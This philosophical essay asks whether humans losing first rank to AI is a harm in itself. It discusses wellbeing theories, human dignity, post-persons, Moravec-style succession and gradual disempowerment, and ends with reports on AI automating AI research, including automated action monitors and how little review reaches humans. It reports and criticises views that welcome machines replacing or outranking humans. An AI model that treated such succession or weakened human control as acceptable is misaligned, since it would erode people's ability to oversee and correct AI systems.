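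First the government pays her a pension equal to her old salary, which raises her wellbeing by 12. Next she regains control, both at work and over her life outside it, and gains another 9. Then the distress lifts, which is worth 5. Suppose that all the theories agree on these figures. Together they make 26, so

total loss = 12 (income) + 9 (control) + 5 (distress) + R

where R is whatever remains once she has all of that back and the only difference is that machines are more capable than people. If R is zero, she is back to 80, and her life after the change had come to 54. If R is 2, it had come to 52, and she stops at 78.

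| Theory of wellbeing | R | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | 0 | 26 |
| Desire theory, and she doesn't want humans to be first for its own sake | 0 | 26 |
| Desire theory, and she does want it | 2 | 28 |
| Desire theory that counts only desires about her own life | 0 (disputed) | 26 |
| Objective list without rank | 0 | 26 |
| Objective list with rank | 2 | 28 |

The order in which she gets things back affects some of these figures. If she regained control before the pension, she might negotiate her way back into a job at reduced pay, and control would then be worth 14 and income only 7. The two would still total 21, and R would stay the same, because it is what is missing after everything else has been restored.

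R might also be much larger than 2. For a person who cared more about human supremacy than about her salary, it would be above 12. But the example shows that a large total loss is no evidence that R is above zero. The engineer could lose 26 points, and have every right to be angry, even if rank had no value at all.

### People who were never first

Most people have never been the best at anything. Of the eight billion or so people alive, about four billion are ahead of someone of middling ability at a task. When the first machine overtakes everyone, that person drops one place. He has always lived among people who could do sums faster or tell better jokes, and he didn't think each of them made his life worse, so it would be odd if the machine made it worse just by ranking above him.

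The champion loses more, since she actually goes from first to second. But there are very few champions, and other people overtake nearly all of them within about a decade anyway. We may feel sorry for an aging sprinter without thinking he has a grievance against the young man who beat his record.

The natural reply is that the accountant shared in a rank that belonged to his group. People who had no part in the Moon landings are proud that humans walked on the Moon. Football supporters sincerely say "we won" about matches they didn't play in. So the accountant may have had something to lose, as a supporter does when her club goes down a division.

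But much of what the supporter loses is a feeling, and the test excludes feelings. (How much distress people feel at being outdone is a question for experiments.) We need a case where the loss causes no feeling. Suppose she spends the end of the season at an Antarctic station with a broken radio and dies there in an accident, never learning that her club was relegated. If only her pride mattered, her life was no worse for it, because her pride was intact. But supporters tend to say they care about the club actually doing well, and if that is what mattered, perhaps her life was worse.

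Parfit gave an example against the second answer. He imagines meeting a stranger with a serious disease and strongly wanting her to recover. They never meet again, and she later recovers without his knowing. Parfit thought it implausible that her recovery made *his* life go better. The obvious fix is to count only people's desires about their own lives, and the engineer's wish for humans to stay ahead then no longer seems to count.

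Unfortunately, rewording the desire gets around this repair. She can say that she wants *to be* a member of the most capable kind of mind, which is grammatically a desire about herself. Almost any wish about a group can be reworded this way, which is why the zero in that row of the table is disputed. It seems more promising to ask how much of a person's life the desire has shaped. If a woman has spent thirty years training human players to beat machines at Go and she fails, her life's work has failed. The accountant has the same wish but has never acted on it. I doubt a desire theorist would give the two losses the same weight, and the accountant's may count for almost nothing.

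People's desires also differ. Some people hope that machines will surpass us, and Butler's letter has a passage of mock rapture about those "glorious creatures", free of jealousy and avarice. A desire theorist must count the change as a gain for anyone who sincerely hopes for it. So on this theory, losing first rank harms only the humans who wanted to keep it, in proportion to how much they wanted it.

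First rank is also what economists call a positional good, meaning that its value to its owner depends on others having less of it, as with the best house on the street. Only one party can be first, so if machines gain the place that humans lose, their gain might seem to cancel out the loss.

If machines take first rank from humans, their gain doesn't cancel the loss for humans. When a pickpocket steals forty dollars, his gain equals his victim's loss, but the victim is still forty dollars poorer. The machines' gain matters only when adding up the good in the world as a whole, and even then only if machines can be well or badly off. If they can't, gaining first rank does them no good.

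Human rank also differed from most positional goods, such as the best house on the street, because all humans could share it. It excluded only other animals, which so far as we know never minded. Defenders of rank therefore have a fair point that its loss could disappoint a great many people while making nobody happier. But the loss is a harm of its own only if lacking first rank leaves people worse off, and the example of other animals raises a doubt about that. Chimpanzees have suffered terribly from sharing a planet with a more capable species, through hunting and the loss of their forests, but nobody counts our greater intelligence as a further injury to them. One can answer that chimpanzees have no idea of rank and so can't want it, but that answer makes the harm depend on wanting rank, and some people don't want it.

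### Each person, or humanity as a whole

It is harder to say whether losing first rank harms the grandchildren of the people alive when it happens. Harman's paper is about the non-identity problem, which arises when an act affects who will come to exist. In her example, a country adopts a careless policy on radioactive waste. The policy changes where people work and what they do at home, which changes who meets whom and when couples conceive. Children born later suffer burns and early cancers, but without the policy they would never have existed. If harming people requires making them worse off than they would otherwise have been, the policy has harmed none of these children.

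Harman takes this as a reason to give up the comparison, because burns and cancer are harms whatever the alternative was. Machines that overtook people would change working lives at least as much as a waste policy would, so most of the people born a few decades afterwards would owe their existence to the change. Under the counterfactual formula, they would therefore have lost nothing by it. On Harman's account, poverty, powerlessness or unhappiness could harm them, but coming second to machines would not, because it isn't a bad state like burns or cancer. On both accounts, then, coming second does not itself harm these people.

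Perhaps, then, the victim is humanity itself, which had a rank before any of its present members were born. We do say that groups lose rank, as when an orchestra loses its standing as the best in the country. But when asked who is worse off for that, we name the players, the audience and the old conductor who built the orchestra up, and it is hard to say who is left after them. A nation that loses its independence might be a stronger example, since a nation has a government and something like purposes of its own, but humanity has neither. Humanity also doesn't feel anything, so a hedonist can't count it as a victim, and its desires are just those of its members, which conflict.

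There is also a risk of counting the same loss twice. Suppose a billion people want humans to rank first, and each loses two units of wellbeing when humans no longer do. The total is two billion units, which is large even though no single person has lost much. Adding a further loss for humanity as a whole would count those units again.

Someone could hold that a history in which humans lead is better than one in which machines do, although it is better for no one in particular. Harman discusses this kind of explanation in connection with the waste policy and rejects it there, because there are sick children and their sickness explains what is wrong. Nobody is sick in the imagined society, so that reason for rejecting the explanation does not apply. But a harm in its own right has to be bad *for* someone, and a person could hold that human leadership makes a history better even if everyone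 would be just as well off without it.

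## Arguments from human dignity and cosmic significance

In *Human Dignity*, the political theorist George Kateb (2011) thinks that humanity has a standing that doesn't depend on how well anyone's life goes. He divides dignity into the equal status of individuals and the stature of the human species, which he considers greater than that of any other species on Earth. He calls dignity an "existential" value because it concerns what people are, whereas morality, as he uses the word, is about preventing suffering. So humanity could in principle lose stature without anyone suffering, which is the kind of loss the all-else-equal test is meant to detect.

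Kateb derives human stature from language. Language lets people make and remake a second world alongside the natural one, which in his view frees them partly from natural causes and makes them creative and unpredictable. No other species has this freedom, and for that reason alone he concludes that humanity is "the highest species". This freedom also gives people a job no other animal can do, which is to look after nature, find out the truth about it and marvel at it. He thinks a universe no mind knew about might as well not exist.

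Kateb compares humans with animals and doesn't mention AI, but he assumes only "for the time being" that the universe contains no other minds within our reach. If a machine came to talk, invent things and understand cosmology as well as any person, humans would no longer be the only beings of their kind. Kateb infers that humans are the highest beings from their being the only ones of their kind, so his case for human stature would fail even if the machine were no better than us. He could answer that the machine belongs to the second world that people made, so its cosmology is to their credit. That answer works less well for a machine that picks its own questions than for a telescope.

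It is harder to say what people would have lost. If the machine experiences nothing, it can't marvel at the galaxies it catalogs, and people still can. If it does marvel at them, that doesn't reduce people's own wonder. Humanity would stop being indispensable, since the machine could know the universe after people died out, but anyone who shares Kateb's horror of an unknown universe should find that reassuring. The machine's intelligence doesn't injure anyone's dignity either, because for Kateb that means treating a person as less than human, and a machine can outthink her without treating her in any particular way.

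Debes (2011), in a review also titled *Human Dignity*, objects that Kateb needed only to explain what is distinctive about being human, not to show that humans are superior. This answers the worry about machines that outdo people, but it helps less with machines that resemble them, because abilities that machines share no longer make humans distinctive. A safer reply is that people have dignity because they can think, choose and care about things, whether or not anything else can. We already treat one another this way. A judge has no more dignity than the barely literate man she is sentencing, and her education did not reduce his.

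Kateb himself says, in a sentence that Debes quotes, that every person deserves treatment "consonant with the high worth of the species." If individuals' claims to such treatment depend on the worth of the species, then a loss of standing for the species might weaken those claims.

### Shares of value

Many people feel insignificant when they think about how large the universe is. In *Our Cosmic Insignificance* (2013), the Oxford philosopher Guy Kahane argues that the universe's size has no bearing on how much humanity matters in it, which depends instead on whether anyone else exists in it.

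Kahane separates value from significance. A pain is equally bad in a small universe and a vast one, because its badness lies in how it feels. Danaher (2013), in *Are we cosmically insignificant?*, agrees that the universe's size does not reduce this sort of value. Significance is how much attention something deserves, given everything else in view. A stain on a suit deserves some attention on an ordinary morning but none beside a terrible accident, though the stain is the same. If life exists only on Earth, people and other animals are the only things in the universe that deserve concern, and Kahane thinks humans matter immensely. If there are many other civilizations, human significance is "massively diluted".

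Kahane has extraterrestrials in mind, and his argument does not mention AI. But machines with lives of their own would dilute human significance too. He gives no figures, though it is easy to turn his idea into a share:

human share = H / (H + A + M)

H is the total value of human lives, A is that of other animals' lives, and M is that of machines' lives, if they have any. The numbers below are invented.

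| Case | H | A | M | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans and animals, no advanced machines | 90 | 10 | 0 | 90% |
| Machines surpass people but experience nothing | 90 | 10 | 0 | 90% |
| Machines have valuable lives | 90 | 10 | 900 | 9% |
| Machines have valuable lives and cure human diseases | 120 | 10 | 1,870 | 6% |
| No machines; a plague kills half of humanity and all other animals | 45 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

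In the second row, people have completely lost first rank, but their share hasn't changed because, on the usual view, a machine without experiences adds nothing to the total. (It could still be important for its effects, as an approaching asteroid would be.) In the fourth row, human lives go better than ever, but the share is at its lowest. The plague raises the share to 100%, but nobody would want a plague for that reason.

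So a species can become less significant without anyone being worse off. Similarly, whenever a baby is born, each of the eight billion people already alive has a very slightly smaller share of the world's value, but none of them has grounds to complain. Kahane himself says that as individuals we are already drops in an ocean of other people.

One part of his argument is harder to treat this way. He thinks that rarity can add to a thing's value, so that the remains of an ancient statue are worth more if no others like it survive. If human minds are precious partly because they are rare, then a world full of machine minds would reduce their value as well as their share. But if archaeologists dig up a second statue, the first becomes worth less without anything bad happening to it. Unlike a statue, a person can have things go badly for her, but it doesn't follow that her life goes worse whenever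 there are more minds. The value that rarity adds seems to belong to the world that contains her, and she may never notice it or gain from it.

Kahane doesn't think being alone in the universe would be much of an honor anyway, since no one else would be there to notice humanity's importance. He calls that importance a burden, because all the value in the universe would depend on people not destroying themselves. If there were other minds worth caring about, less would depend on us.

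Significance has practical consequences, however, because it concerns who deserves attention, and attention tends to bring hospital beds, land and money. If machines came to deserve far more attention than people do, people might go without these things.

### Beings who count for more

The philosopher Nicholas Agar (2012) takes up that danger in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, but he is writing about people who enhance themselves with biotechnology or cybernetic implants, not about AI. His argument applies to a machine only if the machine has more moral status than a person, where having moral status means counting morally in one's own right. A machine could be far cleverer than people without having any moral status.

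The bioethicist Allen Buchanan, Agar's opponent, doubts that anything could have a higher moral status than a person. He treats personhood as a threshold. Anyone who can reason about what to do and hold others accountable meets it, and reasoning better doesn't raise their status.

Agar replies that there may be a higher threshold for moral status. A language school puts students with quite different levels of Spanish in the same intermediate class, but a student who improves enough moves to the advanced one. We recognize one status for rocks, which count for nothing, another for animals such as sheep, and a third for persons. Agar thinks a fourth is likely, since reasoning can go on improving without limit, and he calls the beings who have it "post-persons". He doesn't expect us to be able to describe what earns them this status, because anyone who fully understood the reasoning involved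 would be capable of it and so would already be a post-person. Three cases aren't many to generalize from, and Agar admits that arguments of this kind are limited.

He then asks what would happen to ordinary people. Most of us accept that it can be right to sacrifice a few people in an emergency, for instance to send workers to their deaths in a nuclear plant if that is the only way to save a town. But we don't accept sacrificing people to gain a benefit, such as killing a patient to find a cure, however many others it would help. Agar considers two explanations for this protection. People may have it because they can reason, in which case they would keep it after post-persons arrive. Or they may have it because nobody else involved has a higher status, in which case they would lose it.

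Agar favors the second explanation because we permit this kind of sacrifice wherever one party has a higher status. We feed carrots to rabbits, and researchers perform lethal experiments on rhesus monkeys to find treatments for human diseases. Post-persons might be entitled to experiment on us for the same reason, and they needn't be cruel to do it. Agar assumes that they will treat people exactly as people deserve, but that people will deserve different treatment once post-persons exist.

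This argument comes closer than Kateb's or Kahane's to making rank matter in itself. People have lost a protection because someone above them has appeared, although nobody's abilities have declined. Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, calls this loss a "meta-harm" because it consists in becoming more liable to permissible harm.

When a country introduces conscription, a man who becomes liable to be sent to war has good reason to worry. But if no war comes, and he never worries, it is hard to say how the law made his life worse. We can likewise suppose that post-persons never find a use for Agar's people. The only remaining change is that it would have been right to sacrifice them if a use had turned up. Some readers will feel that this is already a loss, since a person whom others may use has a lower standing than one whom they may not.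 But if asked why that lower standing is bad, they will probably mention the uses. Agar concludes that people would be "more likely to suffer significant harms," so the loss he describes is instrumental. It is also a loss of moral status, which need not follow from losing first rank in ability.

Other writers doubt that superior beings who were just would sacrifice us. *Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011), from Speaking of Research, imagines a visit from advanced aliens and argues that a moral civilization would not experiment on another moral species, because all moral agents are equals. This is the same threshold Buchanan uses. It suits Speaking of Research, which defends experiments on animals, but it may still be correct.

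Sparrow (2012), in *The Perils of Post-Persons*, is gloomier than Agar. He suggests that post-persons might decide, as we do about small children, that we fall below the threshold for reasoning. A creature that lives for 100,000 years might regard us as gadflies who can't hold a thought long enough to argue. He also thinks that what post-persons would actually do matters more than what they would be entitled to do. People treat animals far worse than their own moral views allow, so he sees little reason to expect post-persons to respect us. The harm he describes is mistreatment, and a theory of rank adds little to that account.

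Douglas answered Agar in the same issue of the *Journal of Medical Ethics*. Agar had argued that people would get too little in return for their lost protection. He compared them to monkeys that suffer in research on Parkinson's disease, since nobody would give a monkey the new treatment while human patients were waiting for it. Douglas points out that the comparison is unfair because real people often mistreat monkeys, while Agar's post-persons never mistreat anyone. We would need to know how monkeys would fare if people treated them only as morality allows, which might include compensating them. It isn't obvious that the monkeys would then be worse off than in a world without people.

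Douglas also argues that creating post-persons could be right even if it made ordinary people worse off. He imagines a godlike observer deciding whether to add humans to a world that has all the present animals but no humans. Adding them would make the animals' lives worse, but many of the humans would have rich and fulfilling lives. Few of us think the observer would clearly be wrong to add them. Persson (2013) similarly objects in *Is Agar biased against ‘post-persons’?* that what is bad for ordinary people need not be bad overall.

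Neither reply shows that no one loses anything. An airport may greatly benefit a region while the family next to the runway still can't sleep. But both replies raise the possibility that, if greater beings would have greater lives, people should be glad to make way for them.

### Succession

Hans Moravec, a roboticist who worked at Carnegie Mellon University, has held this view about machines for decades. The Futurist (1999) described the future in his book *Robot* as a long retirement for humanity, starting perhaps in 2050. Robots would do all the work and provide more wealth, health and pleasure than people have ever had. They would also be so far ahead of us that we might live like pets, or like animals in a nature preserve. This is close to the imagined society of the all-else-equal test, except that people in Moravec's future no longer run anything.

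In *Robot*, Moravec (1999) regards machines as "children of our minds". In his view, they will grow out of us, learn our skills and share our goals and values, so we will want them to go further than we did. In a 1995 interview summarized by Elon University, he expected machines to eventually eliminate humans gently and remember them kindly as their creators.

Other writers have since joined him. Sparrow marvels at how cheerfully Moravec, Nick Bostrom and the inventor Ray Kurzweil write about machines surpassing us. Kurzweil predicts that intelligence will spread through the universe and turn all matter and energy into material for thought. Agar remarks that this could include the matter in human bodies. The New Atlantis' *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature* calls such thinkers "extinctionists" and quotes Gregory Paul and Earl Cox, who begin their case for moving beyond the human condition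 by summarizing it as "First we suffer, then we die."

Moravec's comparison with children is a good reply to anyone who thinks that being surpassed must hurt. A carpenter whose daughter becomes a better carpenter usually counts it among the best things in his life, and he would have been sorry to remain the better one. If rank were valuable in itself, his delight would be a mistake, or at least he would have a loss to weigh against it. Most parents would deny that they feel any such loss.

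But the comparison supports less than Moravec needs it to. The carpenter's daughter does not usually remove him from the workshop, even gently. A person can be surpassed and still live a long life, while being killed by a machine is a harm whatever the victim thought of its abilities. The comparison also assumes that the machines will share our values. If they don't, taking over what we have would not make them our heirs.

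It also matters whether the machines would be conscious. Kahane's argument gives some support to succession, since he says it isn't especially important, from the point of view of the universe, that the beings who carry value are human. Others could do as well or better. But if unconscious machines replaced us and no other life existed, nothing would matter to anyone, whatever the machines calculated or built. On Kahane's account, that would be among the worst things that could happen. Advocates of succession therefore need to be very sure that the successors would be conscious, which is hard to establish.

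### Williams and the well-meaning aliens

Suppose the successor is conscious, wise and kind, and would enjoy life on Earth more than we do. Would people then have to give way to it? The English philosopher Bernard Williams considered a similar case in his essay "The Human Prejudice", in which aliens who are cleverer and better than we are conclude that the universe would be better off without our prejudices, or without us. Williams thought the only question left to ask was "Which side are you on?", as quoted by Speaking of Research.

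*A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau, 2016) reconstructs Williams's argument. Williams denied that there is a cosmic point of view from which humans, or anything else, could be important. He thought it was enough that human beings matter more *to us*. His opponents want a better reason for caring about humans, such as rationality or the capacity to suffer. Williams asked why that feature should count. If they answer that we value it, then we value human beings too, and neither preference is better justified than the other. If they answer that the feature is simply better, they are assuming the cosmic point of view that Williams denied.

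On this view, people who resisted the aliens would be acting out of loyalty to their species, much as a small nation might resist being absorbed by a larger one. Williams knew that groups have told lies and committed violence in the name of such loyalties. But he thought a person could have the loyalty without the lies, and he doubted that anyone who rejected the loyalty could find a reason to resist.

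Peter Singer, the utilitarian philosopher Williams used as his main example of the opposing view, accepts that consequence. The economist Tyler Cowen described to him a version of the case in which the aliens would be happier on Earth than people are, and doubted that any utilitarian would fight for the aliens. Singer answered that he would. He thinks we should ask whether the aliens are right before we choose a side.

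Julian Savulescu, who thinks that people could have duties to beings greater than themselves, rejects this loyalty to humans. He argues that a racist could also call race a basic reason that needs no support. He adds that a person can care about suffering without believing that it matters to the universe, because suffering is bad for whoever undergoes it. Grau replies that Williams was describing how these attitudes usually work. Racists tend to back up their preference with false claims, about intelligence for example, while people who favor humans mostly give no further reason and don't feel they need one. This difference is real, but it doesn't show that the preference for humans is innocent, and Williams admitted this.

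Another difference Williams pointed to is that oppressed human groups eventually speak for themselves and animals never will. AI could be unlike animals in this respect, because a machine with interests of its own might argue its case very well. The reply "but it isn't human" would then sound more like the answers oppressed people have been given.

Kahane rejects Williams's premise. He says that taking up the cosmic point of view only means considering everything that has value, wherever it is, which doesn't require the universe to have a view of its own. He seems to be right about that. But people could accept the aliens' calculation and still refuse to go. If a mother knows that another patient would live longer with the liver her daughter is waiting for, we don't expect her to give up her daughter's place on the list, though we do expect her not to bribe the surgeon. In *Partiality for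 Humanity and Enhancement*, Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016) examine whether people may favor humanity as they favor family, friends or country, and complain that Williams never fully developed the idea. In particular, he left it unclear how much people may do to others out of loyalty.

Even without those limits, Williams's argument bears on the value of ranking first. The mother did not favor her daughter because the girl was the best patient on the list. If people care about one another because they are human, and not because humans are the greatest beings around, they can keep doing so after something greater appears. If the aliens were wiser than us and left us alone, nobody would have to pick a side. Williams's argument may give people a reason to resist being removed, but it gives them no reason to mind being surpassed.

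## Losing the power to decide

People could keep making the decisions after machines overtook them in rank, but they might also give up that role without meaning to. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) use the title phrase to mean the stepwise loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation in them. This doesn't require a sudden jump in what machines can do, or a machine that wants power.

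### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues think institutions serve people as well as they do partly because people deliberately control them, such as by voting, striking or boycotting a company. But they think the bigger reason is that institutions can't function without people.

A woman can buy coffee in the morning because farmers, truck drivers and baristas want to earn a living, and she can pay for it because she has sold her own work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and for more than a century about 60% of national income has gone to pay for labor. So people do most of the work and, through what they buy, decide what most of it is for.

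Governments need people too, as taxpayers, clerks and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues follow the sociologist Charles Tilly in arguing that this need pushed rulers to build schools and grant political rights. Even a dictator has to worry that his police will refuse an order. Governments that can live on oil money instead of taxes, in what political scientists call rentier states, tend to listen to their citizens less. Culture has also depended on people to spread ideas and customs, so an ideology that ruined everyone who held it would eventually die out.

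Replacing people weakens all of this. A firm whose AI picks suppliers in seconds will undercut a rival that waits for a manager's approval. Firms can copy software as often as they like and run it all night, and minimum wage laws don't apply to it. Once people expect machines to take over a job, fewer of them train for it, which makes the machines more necessary. In one simplified model in the paper, wages rise for a while and then collapse before automation is complete, so workers might be reassured at first.

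As wages shrink, people spend less and pay less tax. A government that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to educate its citizens or keep them satisfied. If machines do the policing, there are no officers to refuse an order to fire on a crowd. Ideas can also spread without depending on human believers when machines write songs, recommend them and keep lonely people company.

Kulveit and colleagues warn that using one institution to repair another can backfire. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone a generous income. People can buy things again, but they now live on payments from a government that no longer needs anything from them. Meanwhile, the companies spend some of their profits lobbying for lighter rules, which increase their profits further.

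The researchers distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment, and the first could lead to the second. Suppose people direct 90 units of spending in an economy of 100. AI then expands the economy to 1,000, and the spending that people direct doubles to 180. Their share has still fallen from 90% to 18%, which is relative disempowerment. This hardly matters when they buy shirts, because factories can make more of them. But the supply of land is nearly fixed, so it goes to the highest bidder. People might then struggle to pay for food and housing, which both require land, even as the economy booms. That would be absolute disempowerment.

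### Objections to the mechanism

The descendants of workers who lived through earlier waves of automation mostly ended up richer. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could be different, because earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved into more complex work, which AI could also do. Their argument depends on AI doing practically everything. As long as one necessary step still needs a person, that person may become more valuable. The Decoder reports that human review of code has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The reviewers may have more leverage than before until a machine can do their job.

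People might not notice that they are losing the power to decide in time to stop it, because economic growth could hide the loss. Even if they did notice, a country that held back on AI would fall behind its neighbors, and the most powerful economies might end up being the ones where people had the least say. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, is more hopeful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he argues that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it and the societies that govern it. Kulveit and colleagues also believe that people can still intervene, but say that no one has a concrete and plausible plan.

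Owning the machines might not be enough for people to keep their influence. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge, who points out that English landowners lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite starting from a very strong position. But landowners who no longer ran the country could still live very well, so the example is better evidence that owners can lose power than that their lives would get worse.

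Kulveit and colleagues think that people could lose control, and society could drift away from human interests, even if every AI system did what its owner wanted. A traffic jam is similar, because the drivers are all going where they want to go but none of them wants the jam. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise classes gradual loss of control as unintentional and involving many agents.

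*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes scenarios of this kind for assuming that AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose their influence. AI depends on chip factories, power stations and orderly trade, so a society in bad enough trouble might stop producing better AI before people had lost all their influence. This objection is weaker against relative disempowerment, where the economy thrives throughout.

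The comparison with oil states is probably the best historical evidence for the mechanism, but it isn't decisive. Norway was a democracy before it found its large oil reserves and still is one, which suggests that institutions can outlast the dependence that helped create them, at least for some decades.

### If the machines rule well

Kulveit and colleagues say that disempowerment would be "an enormous loss of human potential" even if life got no worse, because humanity could no longer direct resources toward ends it chose. If people would have used those resources to live better, this is a loss of welfare like any other. If machines used the resources just as well, it is less clear what people would lose.

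The imagined society of the all-else-equal test is rich, safe and content. If machines ran it well and nobody could overrule or replace them, the philosopher Philip Pettit would say that its people were not free. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argues that a person is unfree if someone has the power to interfere with her arbitrarily, without having to take her interests and opinions into account, even if nobody uses that power. Pettit calls this domination, and his standard example is a slave with a kind master. The master may never give an order that the slave dislikes, but the slave lives as he pleases only as long as the master allows it.

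People in the machine-run society are in much the same position. They speak, travel and work as they like because the machines let them. Their contentment doesn't show that they are free, since a slave can be content too.

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, two critics of Pettit's theory, think that the danger of interference explains what is wrong in such cases. Real masters lose their tempers, or die and leave their slaves to a crueler son. If a master could never interfere, it would be less obvious that his slave was unfree. This could matter in practice, because engineers might one day build a machine ruler that could not turn cruel. Pettit would probably answer that people are free only if they can control whoever has power over them, however good that ruler is. But his theory also requires someone who dominates. A mountain range does not dominate people, even though it limits where they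 can go, and if people lost control through gradual disempowerment, there might be no single master.

Even if Pettit is right, his complaint isn't about human centrality. A well-meaning human dictator would dominate his subjects in the same way, even though humans would still be making all the decisions. If a machine took over from him and ruled exactly as he had, his subjects would be no less free than before. They might reasonably have preferred the man, but only for safety, because he needed soldiers who could refuse to obey him.

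The argument from collective self-government is that people should make their common rules together, even if someone else would make better ones. Many colonies wanted independence even from administrators who had built them good railways. John Stuart Mill gave one reason for self-government in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861). He expected that people ruled by a despot wise enough to manage everything well would become passive, since few people think hard about matters they can't affect. But passivity is only a consequence of losing control, and we can imagine a society whose people lose control yet stay as active as ever.

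To test whether losing the power to decide is a harm in itself, suppose that machines can predict exactly how everyone would vote after a full debate, and that they enact the result without holding the vote. The people get the laws they would have chosen. Some readers will think they have lost nothing but the inconvenience of voting. Others will compare it to a phone that sends a man's mother the exact birthday message he would have written. She may feel that she hasn't heard from him, because he didn't send it himself.

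I find this a more plausible remainder than anything that came from losing first rank. It is still limited, because in a country of forty million voters no single person decides very much, and someone who never votes or goes to a meeting has little to lose. But the grandchildren could complain too, not only their grandparents, since they would be living without a say in the laws, whoever had ruled before. If self-government is part of freedom, they would have lost freedom, which is an old kind of harm, though on an unusually large scale.

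Welfarists believe that only people's wellbeing matters in itself, so many of them would value control only as insurance. Fire insurance can be worth having even if the house never burns, but it would be worthless for a house that couldn't burn. The imagined society is safe by assumption, so on this view its people lose nothing by giving up control.

Real societies are in a different position. Suppose that each year there is a 1% chance that the machines go badly wrong in a way that people could correct only if they still had the power to. The chance of at least one such failure in a century is

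1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The 1% figure is invented, but it illustrates why a welfarist can oppose handing over control as firmly as Pettit does, especially if a failure might be permanent.

People who keep the power to overrule a better decision-maker as insurance will sometimes use it wrongly, and if the machine is choosing treatments in a hospital, patients will die as a result. For a welfarist, there must be some level of machine reliability at which people should give up that power. Pettit and the defenders of self-government can say that people should keep it anyway and accept some worse decisions.

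### Achievement and purpose

Losing a role can also leave people with less to take credit for. Writers on the ethics of AI often worry about responsibility gaps, in which a machine does harm and no person clearly deserves the blame. In *Automation, Work and the Achievement Gap* (2021), John Danaher and Sven Nyholm describe the reverse, in which a good result is no longer anyone's accomplishment. To achieve something, a person has to contribute to the result through her own effort and skill. A doctor who spots a tumor that two colleagues missed has achieved something. If software spots it and the doctor signs the report, the patient benefits just as much, but the doctor has contributed very little.

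The doctor needed to do a substantial part of the work. She didn't need to be first at anything, unlike the mathematician who wanted to be the first to find a proof. She may still have the final say over every report she signs, but that power wouldn't be enough if she no longer did much of the work.

Some achievement may shift from doing the work to directing it. A film director gets credit for a film although other people act in it and build the sets, and someone who sets machines a very good question might deserve credit too. But a hospital that needed thirty doctors to read scans won't need thirty people to think of questions. Some people would also lose less than others. A man who has spent years moving boxes around a warehouse may never have felt that he was achieving much, and might be glad to stop.

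Nick Bostrom goes beyond Danaher and Nyholm's question of who deserves credit for a result. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), he asks why anyone would still make an effort in a "solved world", where technology can do everything that people do. Losing their jobs would be only the shallow part of people's redundancy. They would also lose the practical reasons for much of what they do outside work. Nobody would need to exercise if a drug kept them fit, or to study if a machine could put the knowledge straight into their heads.

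One of his answers is that people can give themselves goals they can meet only through their own effort. A golfer wants to get the ball into the hole with a club, so a machine that dropped it in for her would be no help. Other purposes come from relationships. If a man wants his sister to sing at his wedding, a better singer can't take her place. Purposes like these can remain after machines surpass people, and may be enough for a good life.

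People in the imagined society could have plenty of such purposes, but nothing very serious would depend on whether they pursued them. If a nurse stayed in bed, no patient would suffer. On an objective list theory of wellbeing, this may make her life worse even though she is content. But she can be needed in this way only if other people are in danger. She may miss being needed in a town where nobody falls ill, but it would be perverse to want people to become ill again for her sake.

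### How far the role has moved

In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the figures use a scale developed by the research group Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human involved. "Leads" corresponds to AL4, where AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, where AI at least collaborates with people.

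So Claude could "lead" a project that a person had chosen and could stop. At AL5 it would also find the problem, work out a solution and put it into use. Anthropic said that none of the work it measured had reached that level. The company based its estimates on internal records such as Slack messages, and noted that its own models made the ratings.

According to Mint's figures, about 30,000 AI agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August, and they made more than a billion decisions that month. An automated monitor checked every action before it happened and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000 in total. Another system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those cases reached a person. People presumably wrote the rules, but they see very few of the individual decisions. Kulveit and colleagues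 had predicted that reviewing machines' decisions might require more machines.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, also reported on its research in a September 2026 post titled *Research acceleration*. It said it had a system that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but that "people still set our research priorities." If that is accurate, people there have handed over a good deal of work but kept the most important decisions.

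People may find it harder to keep the power to decide if machines become better at deciding. Anthropic's June 2026 report *When AI builds itself*, as summarized by gentic.news, compared models with humans at choosing the next step in a research session. The best model's choice was better than the human's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. People were still better at judging which problems mattered and when to abandon an approach. Epoch AI has suggested sorting companies' records of AI use into categories such as writing an experiment's code and deciding which experiment to run next. A single percentage for "research" mixes the two, and a researcher who hands over only the coding has kept most of her role.

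CSET's *When AI Builds AI* warns that information on this subject comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary releases by companies. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to bring in outside evaluators with access comparable to its employees'. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking whether people's ability to oversee the research keeps up as it accelerates, something the 26% figure can't show.

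Anthropic has also tried to slow the handover a little. According to techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker*, the company will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to make later models more capable. The blogger doubts that this means much, since Anthropic decides which work is exempt. He also quotes the company's stock market filing, in which it warns investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". Kulveit and colleagues describe the same competitive pressure.

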